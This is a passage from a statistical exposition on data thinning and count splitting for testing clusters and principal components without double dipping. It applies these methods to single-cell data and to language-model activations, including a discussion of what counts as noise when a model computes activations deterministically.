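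The test is therefore about those particular groups. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) say so explicitly for Poisson counts in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, where the quantity they test depends on the training part. In their simulations of 2,700 cells and 2,000 genes, the false positive rate stayed at its nominal level for a range of ε. They recommend ε = 0.5 to balance good labels against a powerful test. That value is close to the best choice for the second table above. Raising ε to 0.8 there would label 81% of rows correctly but reduce the expected z to about 4.

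A large z shows that the row means in the two groups differ on average, which can happen even when the row means don't form separate clusters. If the row means in the second table formed a bell curve with the same variance, instead of sitting at −1 and 1, k-means would split the curve in the middle, and the expected z would be about 4.6, hardly less than before. The twelve clusters that Okcu and colleagues found in sentence activations could pass this test even if the model's internal states varied smoothly.

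### Choosing the number of clusters

To choose k, the analyst runs k-means on the training part with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each k, μ̂(X⁽¹⁾) is the table that results from replacing every training row with the centre of its cluster. In their paper on data thinning, Neufeld and colleagues score this table by its average squared distance from the test part:

L(k) = ‖X⁽²⁾ − ((1 − ε)/ε) μ̂(X⁽¹⁾)‖² / (nd)

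The factor (1 − ε)/ε puts the two parts on the same scale, because the training rows have means εμᵢ and the test rows have means (1 − ε)μᵢ.

Because the centres are independent of the noise in the test part, the expected loss is the variance of the test noise plus the average squared distance between the rescaled centres and the true means of the test rows. The variance is the same for every k. The distance is large when there are too few clusters, because rows with different means share a centre. When there are too many, the extra centres fit noise in the training part that does not recur in the test part, so the loss rises again.

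If the centres are scored on the same data used to fit them, the loss keeps falling as clusters are added, because the centres also fit the noise. With one centre per row, that loss would be zero, while the test loss would be (1 − ε)/ε times the original noise variance.

The expected losses below are for large tables with one column, noise variance 1 and ε = 0.5. In each case k-means finds the centres in the training part.

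| Row means | Centres scored on | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Training part | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| All equal | Test part | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | Training part | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | Test part | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bell curve with standard deviation 2 | Training part | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
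| Bell curve with standard deviation 2 | Test part | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The training losses look much alike in all three cases, but the test losses differ. The test loss is lowest at one cluster when there are no differences and at two when there are two groups. When the means vary smoothly, it keeps falling as clusters are added, because each extra centre fits the curve a little better.

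Groups are harder to distinguish from a smooth spread in wider tables. If we add 19 columns of pure noise to the bell-curve table, the loss per entry is 0.55 with one cluster and 0.53 with two. As k approaches the number of rows, the centres fit the noise in all 20 columns and the loss rises towards 1. The loss is therefore lowest at some k in between, even though the table has no groups. A minimum at k = 7 means that seven centres predict the test part best, but it does not show that there are seven kinds of row.

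The loss can also miss groups that the z test detects. For the table with means at −1 and 1, the expected loss is 0.75 with one cluster and 0.88 with two, so the analyst would choose one cluster even though the expected z is 5. The loss is higher with two clusters because k-means puts the training centres at about −0.70 and 0.70, while the test rows in the two groups average only −0.26 and 0.26. With ε = 0.5, the groups must be about 2.5 noise standard deviations apart before two clusters have the lower expected loss. Raising ε to 0.8 makes the two losses nearly equal for this table.

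In *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023) simulated counts of two genes in 100 cells, with no true differences between the cells, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average loss fell steadily as k rose from 1 to 10 when they used the same data for clustering and testing. It also fell when they split the cells into training and test sets and labelled the test cells by their nearest training neighbours. Thinning gave the correct answer of one cluster.

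In their thinning paper, Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on tables of gamma-distributed data that did contain clusters. The smaller design had 400 rows and two columns, with four clusters of 100 rows centred at (40, 4), (4, 40), (40, 40) and (2, 2). In each column, the standard deviation within a cluster was about 22% of the mean. The larger design had 1,000 rows and 100 columns, with ten clusters of 100 rows. In nine of the clusters, values averaged 20 in a block of 20 columns and 2 in the other columns, and neighbouring blocks overlapped by ten columns. In the tenth cluster, values averaged 2 in every column.

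The researchers ran k-means on the training part, fitted a gamma distribution to each column of each cluster, and measured how well these distributions predicted the test part. In both designs, the average loss was lowest at the true number of clusters, whether they used a single split with ε = 0.5 or 0.8 or five equal folds. With squared error, the minimum was at or near the true number.

Small values of ε were enough in these designs because the clusters were easy to find. The results show that the procedure works when the clusters are clear and the analyst knows the gamma shape parameter exactly, but they are less informative about weak clusters or an uncertain noise level.

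### Why choosing k and testing clusters needs three parts

Choosing k by the loss and then testing whether two of the chosen clusters differ is double dipping again if both steps use the same test part. Suppose k-means divides a group of rows into two equal halves and ε = 0.5. This division lowers the loss only if the gap D in the test part is more than half the gap between the two training centres. The analyst therefore tests for a gap only when the test part already has one.

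In the table of 200 rows with equal means, this causes little trouble because D would have to exceed 5.6 standard errors before the loss favoured two clusters. Small clusters cause more trouble. Suppose k-means divides ten rows with equal means into two groups of five, with training centres about 1.13 apart. The standard error of D is 0.45, and noise pushes D above half the distance between the centres, where the loss favours two clusters, about 10% of the time. A nominal 5% test would report a difference in about 24% of the divisions that the loss favours.

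The remedy is to thin each row into three parts, find clusters in the first, choose k on the second and test the clusters on the third. This leaves less information for each step. With three equal parts, the expected z for the table with means at −1 and 1 falls from 5.2 to 3.6. The analyst can recover some of this loss by adding the first two parts once k is fixed and rerunning k-means on the sum. The expected z then rises to 4.8, and the test is still valid because the third part is independent of the first two.

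*Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (Qu, 2026) describes a different case in which two parts were not enough. A topic model describes each cell as a mixture of gene programs, which are sets of genes that tend to be active together. The paper's models use a neural network called an encoder to estimate the mixture from the cell's counts. Qu took 104,400 cells from a lupus study and made 300 genes irrelevant by shuffling their counts among cells of the same type from the same donor. Any association between these genes and the programs was then a false positive.

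When Qu used the same counts throughout, 36% of the tests were false positives at the 5% level. Fitting the model on half of the counts and testing on the other half gave 38%. The rate stayed high because the encoder estimated each cell's mixture from the held-out counts, which included the count of the gene under test. When Qu used separate thirds to fit the model, estimate the mixtures and test the genes, the rate fell to 7.7%.

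Qu's three parts are used differently from the three needed to choose k, since all choices about the model are made on the first third. The error is closer to labelling test rows by their nearest training centre, because in both cases the test part helps to define the comparison and then supplies the evidence for it. Qu also found that the two-part split looked sound in a simulation with 3,000 cells, probably because the simulation was too small to reveal the encoder's effect. A small trial on activations could also fail to reveal this kind of leak.

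### A trial on blood cells of known type

In simulations, the analyst can make the noise model exactly right. The review by Neufeld and colleagues includes a test on real data, using blood cells that other researchers had physically sorted into types before counting their RNA. The negative control contained 1,000 monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Neufeld and colleagues left out the 1,000 most variable genes and kept the next 1,000, so that few real differences would remain. The positive control contained 1,999 cells, a mix of monocytes and B cells, and used the 1,000 most variable genes.

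They divided each set into two clusters with k-means and tested every gene for a difference between the clusters. They thinned the counts once assuming a Poisson distribution and once assuming a negative binomial distribution, with ε = 0.5 both times.

If the cells in the negative control are all alike, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Double dipping gave p-values that were much too small. Both kinds of thinning gave p-values that were closer to an even spread but still too small. The reviewers think this is probably because the counts do not quite follow either distribution, which would leave the two parts dependent. For negative binomial thinning, they also had to use the same counts to estimate how variable each gene was.

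However, the monocytes may not all be alike, so some of the small p-values may be correct. The reviewers found that slightly different ways of building the negative control gave very different results. The trial therefore suggests that thinning reduces false positives in real data, but it can't show how many remain.

In the positive control, the clusters matched the true cell types almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 for Poisson thinning and 0.98 for negative binomial thinning. Double dipping also scored 0.99, so giving up half of the information hardly affected the clusters. At a threshold of p < 0.01, double dipping found differences in 800 of the 1,000 genes. Poisson thinning found differences in 714 genes, including 703 of those 800, and negative binomial thinning found them in 693, including 682 of the 800.

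Thinning therefore kept most of the findings when the groups were clear. Some of the missing genes were probably lost because the test part contains less information, and others may be false positives from double dipping. The data can't separate these explanations, because the sorting shows each cell's type but not which genes truly differ.

### When two analysts get different clusters

Because the split is random, two analysts with the same table may get different clusters. Neufeld and colleagues point out in their review that the analysts would then be testing different hypotheses, and that scientists uncomfortable with this may prefer methods that cluster the original data. Nakamura makes the related objection that thinning tests the clusters in a noisy copy, when the analyst may care about the clusters in the observed data.

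This matters less when the clusters are clearer. In the one-column table with means at −2 and 2, two analysts using ε = 0.5 would give the same label to about 89% of the rows. With means at −1 and 1, they would agree on about 75%. For the blood cells, where the clusters almost exactly matched the true types, different splits should rarely change conclusions about which cells belong together.

This agreement is not evidence of real clusters. When all the row means are equal, the two analysts agree on about 67% of the rows, compared with 50% by chance. This is because both training parts contain half of the same original values and so share some noise. Raising ε to 0.8 increases their agreement to about 80%, although this table has no structure.

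A fairer check compares the two parts of a single split. In their paper on negative binomial counts, Neufeld and colleagues suggest clustering each part separately and measuring the agreement with the adjusted Rand index. The noise in the two parts is independent, so agreement should be at chance level when there are no clusters. But the index can be low even when there is real structure. For the table with means at −1 and 1, the two clusterings agree on about 64% of the rows, which gives an index of 0.07.

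The same paper shows that a common earlier method is unreliable. The method finds clusters in all the data, then trains a classifier to predict the cluster labels of held-out cells. On simulated cells that were all alike, the classifier's predictions matched the labels of 95% of the cells. A linear probe that predicts cluster labels from activations could be just as accurate when there are no real clusters, because k-means assigns the labels by the activations' position.

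An analyst can reduce the effect of chance by repeating the split and averaging the loss, or by combining the p-values from the repeated splits into a single p-value equal to twice their median. If the row means do not differ, each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.025, so the chance that at least half of them do is at most 5%, however strongly they depend on each other. The combined test is therefore valid, but it only tests whether any row means in the table differ.

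Choosing the random seed before looking at the results also prevents an analyst from trying splits until one gives a small p-value. The clusters still depend on the seed, though, so other analysts may reasonably ask what a different seed would have shown.

Repeating the thinning can't give the analyst a single, already tested clustering of the original table. If an analyst thins the table 100 times and groups together the rows that usually share a cluster, the added noise averages out over the splits, so the combined clusters depend more and more on the original table alone. Each test part is a piece of that table, so none of them is independent of the combined clusters.

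## How are principal directions tested on the second part?

After running PCA on an activation matrix, a researcher might claim that K components are enough to summarise the matrix, that its rows differ along a direction v by more than noise would produce, or that v is one of the main axes along which a whole population of prompts varies. Gaussian thinning can test the first two claims but not the third, because the analyst would need to know those axes before thinning the matrix.

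### Choosing the number of components

An analyst who keeps only the first K components replaces every row with its nearest point in a K-dimensional space. The result is a simplified table called a rank-K approximation. If X̂_K is the rank-K approximation of the training part, the analyst can score it on the test part in the same way as a set of cluster centres:

L(K) = ‖X⁽²⁾ − ((1 − ε)/ε) X̂_K‖² / (nd)

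If the analyst fits and scores the approximation on the same table, the loss falls with every added component. Each drop is proportional to that component's variance, so the curve contains the same information as an "elbow plot" of component variances. If the analyst scores the approximation on the test part instead, adding a component that fits only noise raises the loss.

Neufeld and colleagues found ε = 0.5 too small and ε = 0.8 sufficient for binomial tables with 250 rows and 100 columns, in which each entry counted the successes in 100 trials. The log-odds of success formed a table with ten true components, whose singular values ran from 5 to 14 in steps of 1. A singular value measures a component's strength and is the square root of its sum of squares over all rows. The researchers found the components of the log-odds in the training part, turned each rank-K approximation back into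 probabilities, and measured how well these predicted the test counts.

A rough calculation from the theory of large random matrices shows why the choice of ε mattered. With ε = 0.5, each training count comes from 50 trials, and noise alone produces singular values of up to about 7.3 in the log-odds. Keeping a component lowers the expected loss only if its true strength is above about 6.3, which excludes the two weakest. With ε = 0.8, each training count comes from 80 trials and the required strength drops to about 5.0, so even the weakest component is just strong enough to keep.

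The same paper applies the method to counts of 32,738 genes in 2,700 blood cells. A tutorial for Seurat, a popular software package for single-cell data, uses these cells to teach PCA. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the tutorial's elbow plot suggested about 7 components, and other rules of thumb suggested as many as 12. The current version, Satija Lab's *Set up the Seurat object*, places the elbow at 9 or 10 and keeps 10 components, but describes any choice from 7 to 12 as justifiable.

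Neufeld and colleagues thinned the raw counts with ε = 0.5, assuming a Poisson distribution. They then normalised and log-transformed each part separately and kept the 2,000 genes that varied most in the training part. Choosing genes or scaling columns before thinning would have let the test part influence the training part. The test loss had a clear minimum at seven components.

This replaces a judgement by eye with a rule, but it doesn't show that components 8 to 12 are noise. The training part had only half the information, which favours simple models. The tutorial also notes that genes associated with components 12 and 13 mark rare types of immune cell, although these cell types are hard to tell from noise in a dataset of this size without prior knowledge. It advises readers to keep too many components rather than too few, because keeping only five noticeably harms the later analysis.

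Researchers have since used thinning to choose the rank of more complicated models. Kapner and Miller (2026), in *Reduced-rank generalized bilinear models*, apply it to a model of the effects of many experimental conditions on gene activity. They can't use sample splitting because the model has separate parameters for every cell. Instead, they thin the counts into two halves and plot the test error against the rank. They describe the plot as a guide to the choice, so choosing the rank still takes some judgement by eye.

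### Testing whether rows differ along a direction

Suppose the analyst takes a direction v of length 1 from the training part. Each row i has a coordinate along v in both parts, aᵢ = v · x⁽¹⁾ᵢ in the training part and bᵢ = v · x⁽²⁾ᵢ in the test part. If the rows really differ along v, rows with a high aᵢ should tend to have a high bᵢ as well. The sum of the products measures this agreement:

T = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

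To find out how large T can be by chance, suppose first that every row mean has a coordinate of zero along v. Each bᵢ is then pure noise with mean zero and variance (1 − ε)vᵀΣv. Because the test part is independent of the training part, we can treat the aᵢ as fixed numbers. T therefore has mean zero and

Var(T) = (1 − ε) vᵀΣv Σᵢ aᵢ²

z = T / √Var(T)

If the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, z follows a standard normal distribution exactly, no matter how the analyst chose v from the training part. A real direction makes T positive, so the test is one-sided. The arbitrary sign of a principal component doesn't affect the test, because reversing v flips the signs of both aᵢ and bᵢ.

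Activations rarely average zero, so the analyst must also allow for a shared offset. Suppose 200 rows all have the same mean, with a coordinate of 3 along v, noise variance 1 and ε = 0.5. The rows do not differ at all, yet T would be about 450 with a standard error of about 17, which gives a z of 27. The remedy is to subtract the average training coordinate ā:

T = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)bᵢ

The variance formula changes in the same way, with (aᵢ − ā)² in place of aᵢ². A constant offset in the bᵢ now contributes nothing, because the centred training coordinates add up to zero. An analyst who centred the original table before thinning needs to centre only the training part again.

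Variance explained is computed from a sum of squares. Squared noise is never negative, so it adds to the sum, and PCA picks the direction in which the sum is largest. T instead multiplies each training coordinate by a second measurement with independent noise, so products due to noise alone are positive as often as negative and tend to cancel.

The table below compares the two measures for the first component of the training part. The data have 200 rows and 20 columns, with noise variance 1 in every column and ε = 0.5. The row means vary along a single direction, with the standard deviation shown. All figures are approximate.

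| Standard deviation of row means | Variance explained | Cosine with the real direction | Expected z | Effect of keeping the component on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – | 0 | Rises |
| 1 | 9% | 0.71 | 3 | Rises |
| 1.5 | 11% | 0.92 | 10 | Rises slightly |
| 2 | 14% | 0.96 | 16 | Falls |

Variance explained is nearly the same for a table of pure noise as for one whose row means have a standard deviation of 1, while z is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. As with clusters, the test loss is a much stricter criterion than z. With ε = 0.5, keeping a component lowers the loss only if T is more than half of Σ(aᵢ − ā)², which in this design requires a z of about 11. A component can reflect real differences and still make predictions worse, because its estimated coordinates contain more noise than signal.

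A small p-value means that the row means vary along v, but v may not be the direction along which they vary most. The component in the second row of the table often passes, although its cosine shows that it lies at about 45 degrees to the direction along which the rows really differ. If two real directions are about equally strong, PCA may return two mixtures of them, and both can pass.

The analyst can also estimate how much of the variance along v is real, by subtracting the known noise variance from the variance of the test coordinates:

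(Var(b) − (1 − ε)vᵀΣv) / (1 − ε)²

For the table with a standard deviation of 1, this averages about 0.5, which is the true variance of the row means along the estimated v. The same calculation on the training part, with ε in place of 1 − ε, would give about 1.6, even though the row means have a variance of only 1 along the best possible direction.

A real direction is harder to find when the table has many columns relative to its rows. Suppose the table is large, the noise has the same variance σ² in every column, and there is a single real direction. The first component v is almost unrelated to that direction unless the row means have a standard deviation along it of more than about σ(d/n)^(1/4)/√ε. With d = 2,880 columns, n = 200 rows and ε = 0.5, that limit is 2.8σ. With 25,000 rows it falls to 0.8σ. Below the limit the test is still valid, but it has little to detect because v is mostly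 noise. Raising ε to 0.8 lowers the two limits to about 2.2σ and 0.7σ.

Testing several components requires only a simple correction. Their coordinates are uncorrelated in the training part, so their values of T are independent once that part is fixed. The analyst can test the components in order and stop at the first with a p-value above 0.05. If no component carries real differences, this procedure counts at least one as real in only 5% of datasets. Choosing K by the loss and then testing the chosen components on the same test part would be double dipping, as it is for clusters, so the analyst needs a third part to do both.

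### The same test for networks

Chen, Roch and colleagues (2021) apply a closely related test to networks in *Estimating Graph Dimension with Cross-validated Eigenvalues*. Their matrix A counts the links between every pair of nodes. They randomly assign each link to a training or a test network, which is Poisson thinning. They then find a unit-length eigenvector x̃ of the training network and compute x̃ᵀA_test x̃, which they call a cross-validated eigenvalue.

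An ordinary eigenvalue comes from the same formula, but the same matrix is used to find the eigenvector and to compute its eigenvalue. The eigenvector is chosen to maximise that eigenvalue, so noise inflates it. Chen and colleagues point out that this bias is small for strong components and larger for components with no signal, which hides the gap analysts look for in an elbow plot. The cross-validated eigenvalue removes the bias and provides a z statistic and a p-value for each eigenvector.

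For rectangular tables, Chen and colleagues also give a version that multiplies the test table by the row scores on one side and the column direction on the other. Dividing T by √Σ(aᵢ − ā)² gives the same quantity for activations, so the cross-product test is a Gaussian counterpart of theirs. The main practical difference is that they can estimate the noise from the Poisson counts, whereas a researcher with activations has to know Σ.

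In one simulation, Chen and colleagues built a network of 2,560 nodes with 128 true dimensions. The elbow plot showed no break. The cross-validated eigenvalues fell to about zero after the first 60 or so, which suggests that the data were too weak to reveal the rest. They argue that the number of detectable dimensions may be the right one to report in such cases. For activations, too, the number of components that pass the test depends on the size and noise of the table as well as on the model.

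Chen and colleagues warn that each p-value applies only to the eigenvector from the training network. It can't be attached to an eigenvector recomputed from all the data, because adding the test links can change the order of the eigenvectors or rotate several of them together. A researcher who thins an activation matrix should likewise report and plot the direction found in the training part. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the test share small so that this direction is nearly as good as the one from the full data. They put only 5% or 10% of the links in the test network, which worked because their networks were large.

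### Testing the axes of a population

Some claims are about a population rather than the individual prompts, for example that prompts of a certain kind vary most along v. The natural model for such a claim treats the rows as independent draws from one distribution with a single mean μ and total covariance C. The principal axes of the population are the eigenvectors of C.

Under this model all the variation between rows is random, so C is the covariance that Gaussian thinning needs. An analyst who knew C could calculate its eigenvectors directly and would have nothing to test. Estimating C from the same table doesn't help, because the added noise would then cancel the agreement between the parts in every direction, and T would stay near zero even along a true axis. *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) lists PCA among the problems in which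 the covariance itself may be of interest.

They offer a different way to split the table, which requires neither μ nor C. The analyst chooses an n × n orthogonal matrix Q (one with QQᵀ equal to the identity) whose rows each add up to 1, and computes X′ = QX. Each new row is a weighted combination of all the old ones:

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ

Because the weights add up to 1, each new row still has mean μ. The covariance between new rows i and k is C multiplied by Σⱼ QᵢⱼQₖⱼ, and this sum is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise. Each new row therefore has covariance C and is uncorrelated with the others. If the original rows are Gaussian, the new rows are also independent.

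For example, if the table has three rows and one column, one suitable Q has −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else. It turns the values 0, 3 and 9 into 8, 5 and −1. The mean is still 4 and the sum of squares is still 90. The analyst can now use two of the new values for training and one for testing.

With a larger table, the analyst finds v in some of the mixed rows and measures the variance along it in the rest. With 100 test rows, a 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from about 23% below the measured value to about 35% above it. The analyst can compare the variance along v with the variance along other directions to see whether it is unusually large.

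Ordinary sample splitting is the special case in which Q only reorders the rows. In both methods, a set's share of the information about C equals its share of the rows. Mixing gives more flexibility with small tables, since three rows can be divided into two sets in only three ways but can first be mixed in infinitely many. Unlike sample splitting, mixing requires Gaussian rows. Sample splitting is usually the better choice for a researcher with thousands of prompts.

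Mixing also doesn't work for questions about particular prompts, because each row of the mixed table blends every prompt. Row 17, for example, has no label or coordinate that belongs to prompt 17. If each row has its own mean, the rows no longer share one distribution, and Dharamshi and colleagues recommend treating the whole table as one long observation. They proved that such an observation, like a single value, can't be split into independent parts when its covariance is completely unknown. Testing where a prompt lies on a map therefore still requires outside knowledge of the noise.

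### Splitting a covariance matrix

PCA needs only the column means and covariance matrix, so an analyst can find principal axes without the individual rows. For example, a research group might keep only a running covariance of a model's activations because storing every vector would take too much space. The group could still split that matrix into independent training and test matrices.

The method comes from Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix*. If the n rows of X are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance C, the matrix W = XᵀX follows a Wishart distribution. The analyst splits W in three steps:

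1. Decompose W into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, W = VD²Vᵀ, and let r be the number of eigenvalues above zero.
2. Draw a random n × r matrix Q, uniformly from all those whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
3. Compute X* = QDVᵀ.

The new table X* has n rows and satisfies X*ᵀX* = W. Dharamshi and colleagues proved that its rows are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance C, like the rows the analyst never saw. The analyst can split the new rows into a training set and a test set and compute a covariance matrix from each. A similar procedure works when the mean is unknown but the group has kept the average row.

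The random matrix Q is essential. The simpler table DVᵀ, which leaves out Q, also reproduces W, but in a check with 10,000 simulated matrices its entries were far from Gaussian, while those of X* had the right distribution. In another simulation, with 250 rows and 10 columns, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to choose a setting for a model that identifies which variables are directly related. Splitting the covariance matrix and splitting the original rows gave almost the same setting, about 0.025.

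The analyst must know n, the number of independent rows. This is a problem for activations from running text, because neighbouring tokens share a context. A million tokens from a thousand documents contain less information than a million independent draws, so using the token count as n would make the two covariance matrices agree more closely than they should in theory. A group that plans to store only covariances can avoid the problem by storing two from the start, computed from separate sets of documents.

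### Wave-shaped components

A researcher can still misinterpret a component that passes any of these tests. The clearest examples come from data with a natural order, such as measurements over time. PCA often produces wave-shaped components from such data even when nothing in the data oscillates.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out one case exactly in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018). In a random walk, each position is the last one plus a random step, so the walk has no cycle and no preferred direction. Yet in many dimensions its coordinate on the kth principal component, after t of n steps, is close to a cosine:

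√(2λₖ/n) cos(πkt/n)

Here λₖ measures the component's strength. The first component is half a wave, and each later component adds another half wave. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth looping figure called a Lissajous curve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed these curves very closely. In a long walk, the first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%.

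Data thinning doesn't remove these waves, because both parts contain the same row means. Suppose the row means at 1,000 successive tokens follow a random walk in 100 dimensions, with steps of standard deviation 0.1 in each dimension, and each row has noise of variance 1. With ε = 0.5, the first component would have an expected z of more than 200. The test would correctly show that the row means differ along that direction, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model keeps track of a cycle.

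In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each number, and the first three principal components of these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. The helix could have been an artifact of PCA, and the paper cites several studies in which PCA produced oscillations from data that had none. Noise, smooth change over time or space, and small shifts between observations can all cause these "phantom oscillations". Typically each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more of the variance.

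Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on one of those studies in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. They point out that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the explanation that looks most natural in a plot.

Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons to think that their components are meaningful. First, the networks kept most of their accuracy when the researchers removed all but a few components. This shows that the networks use those directions, but the result could be the same if the components traced a smooth curve with no cycle. Second, the components contain patterns that we would not expect from noise, including a split between even and odd numbers of protons. This is better evidence against a phantom, because a curve that changes smoothly from one number to the next would put 50 and 51 close together.

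They also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape to see how the predictions responded. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. Changing the shape in this way tests whether the network uses it, which no split of the stored vectors can test.

The same question arises for many ordered datasets from language models, such as activations at successive tokens or vectors for numbers, dates and ages. A useful comparison is a simulated series that changes just as smoothly but has no cycle. If its principal components form the same waves, the waves in the activations are evidence only of smooth change.

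## What counts as noise in activations that a model computes without randomness?

A sequencing machine detects only some of the RNA molecules in a cell, so two identical cells would give different counts. The row mean is the expected count, and the noise is the difference between the observed count and that mean. A language model gives the same activation vector each time we run the same prompt under the same conditions. Its activations therefore have no measurement error of this kind, and it isn't obvious what "row = mean + noise" would describe.

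The model can still apply if something about the row could have been different. Suppose a table holds activations for requests, 100 phrased as questions and 100 as commands, and one coordinate is 1 for every question and −1 for every command. K-means finds two clusters. For an analyst who cares about these exact prompts, the row means are 1 and −1 and the clusters are real. Another analyst may care only about what people were asking for, and treat the phrasing as random, with a question and a command equally likely. Every row mean is then zero and the whole difference is noise with variance 1, so the two analysts need a different Σ for the same table.

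### Four possible sources of noise

| What could have been different | What the row mean averages over | What "the cluster is real" means |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the computation | Runs with other batch sizes or hardware | The groups differ by more than rounding error |
| The text that the model generates | Replies to the same prompt | The groups would still differ if the model replied again |
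| The wording of the prompt | Ways of making the same request | The groups would still differ if someone reworded every prompt |
| The choice of prompts | Prompts that could have stood for the same item | The groups would still differ with other examples of each item |

Rounding can change activations even when the prompt and the text stay fixed. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, a model's forward pass (one computation of its activations from an input) gives identical results if all the inputs to the server are the same. But servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after every step, so the order affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

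Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three models. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of two models' prompt vectors identical to the last bit. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, the same change moved Llama-3.1-8B's vectors by a median of 1.3% of their length. Each batch size behaved like an independent draw of noise, so a single run contains noise of about 0.9% of a vector's length.

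This noise is too small to cast doubt on many clusters. Even if all of it lay along the direction under test, two groups of 100 rows whose means differed by 2% of a vector's length would give a z of about 11 with ε = 0.5. Results for single rows are less reliable, since a row's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by about 95% between runs under bfloat16. Khatri also warns that methods based on clustering are more sensitive to rounding than the classifiers in the study.

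Generated text varies much more. Most deployed models generate each token partly at random, and rounding can change the text even without random sampling. In Khatri's tests under bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token for 25% of prompts, even though the model always selected the most probable token. An analyst who averages activations over each reply can treat the prompt as the item and the replies to it as replicates. This is harder for a single sentence, because another reply to the same prompt may contain no matching sentence.

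The effects of sampling and wording need to be measured separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes one way to do this for models' answers. The researchers asked each question with ten random seeds and one fixed wording, then with 30 wordings and random sampling switched off. The standard deviation across seeds measures sampling noise, and the standard deviation across wordings measures sensitivity to wording. The same design would work for activations.

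Rewording a prompt can change which components a model relies on for a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined these sets of components, called circuits, in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into groups according to the template of the prompt, with substantial overlap within a group and hardly any between groups. If activations behave in the same way, rewording a prompt could make its vector jump from one region to another, and a Gaussian centred on the row mean would describe that variation badly.

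The choice of prompts matters most when each row represents something broader than a prompt, as with the 171 emotion vectors, each an average over stories. But if the rows are single prompts drawn from one population, Σ is the total covariance, as it was for a population's principal axes, and there are no differences between row means to test. Testing whether the population contains several kinds of prompt requires sample splitting or a mixture model instead.

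These sources of noise are nested. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the wording of test questions, divides the variance in correct answers into parts for the question, the wording and the run. For activations, the corresponding formula is

total covariance = Cov(item means) + average Cov(wording means within an item) + average Cov(runs within a wording)

An analyst who cares about exact wordings uses only the last term as Σ. If the results should hold across rewordings, Σ also includes the middle term, so some of the apparent structure counts as noise. *Brittlebench* used one run per wording, so it couldn't separate the last two terms and treated its estimate for wording as an upper bound.

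### If there is no noise, is every difference real?

A reasonable objection is that there is nothing to test. A model with fixed weights is a fixed function, and the 200 vectors are exactly what it computes for these 200 prompts, so any difference between them is a fact about the model. Thinning with Σ set to zero leads to the same conclusion, because the training part is then εx and the test part is (1 − ε)x, and every cluster in one reappears exactly in the other.

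The objection is correct for claims about only the activations in the table. A researcher who reports how k-means divided these vectors needs no p-value. But a description of those clusters may not hold for any other prompts.

Researchers usually want to claim more than this, for example that a model distinguishes two kinds of request or has a direction for urgency, and they expect the pattern to survive a change of wording. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this point about circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A component's effect is an exact number for one input and one intervention, but a claim about the circuit for a task concerns the average effect over a population of inputs, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their data, drew new datasets or paraphrased the prompts, they often obtained quite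 different circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers should state a statistical model and measure uncertainty relative to it. For clusters, this means saying what could have varied before reporting a p-value. A p-value based on variation in wording supports a claim about how the model handles a kind of request, but one based on rounding error does not.

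### Why the table does not reveal its own noise

Even after choosing a source of noise, the analyst can't estimate Σ from the activation matrix alone if every row may have its own mean. For example, a matrix might have one column with the values −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. These values could come from two pairs of rows with means of −1 and 1 and very little noise, from four rows with a shared mean of zero and a noise variance of about 1, or from four rows with different means and no noise.

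If the row means follow a Gaussian with covariance B, the rows have covariance B + Σ. Adding more rows makes the estimate of this sum more precise, but we still cannot tell how much of it is B and how much is Σ. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* has a sensible rule for the same problem. It treats the sampling noise as undefined, rather than zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question. The noise in a table with one vector per item is also undefined.

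Clustering the rows and using the spread within the clusters as Σ does not solve this problem, because it assumes a number of clusters, which is what the analyst wants to find out. In the bell-curve example, the variance within each cluster was only 0.36, although the noise variance was 1. Thinning with 0.36 would leave some of the same noise in both parts and make the false clusters look real.

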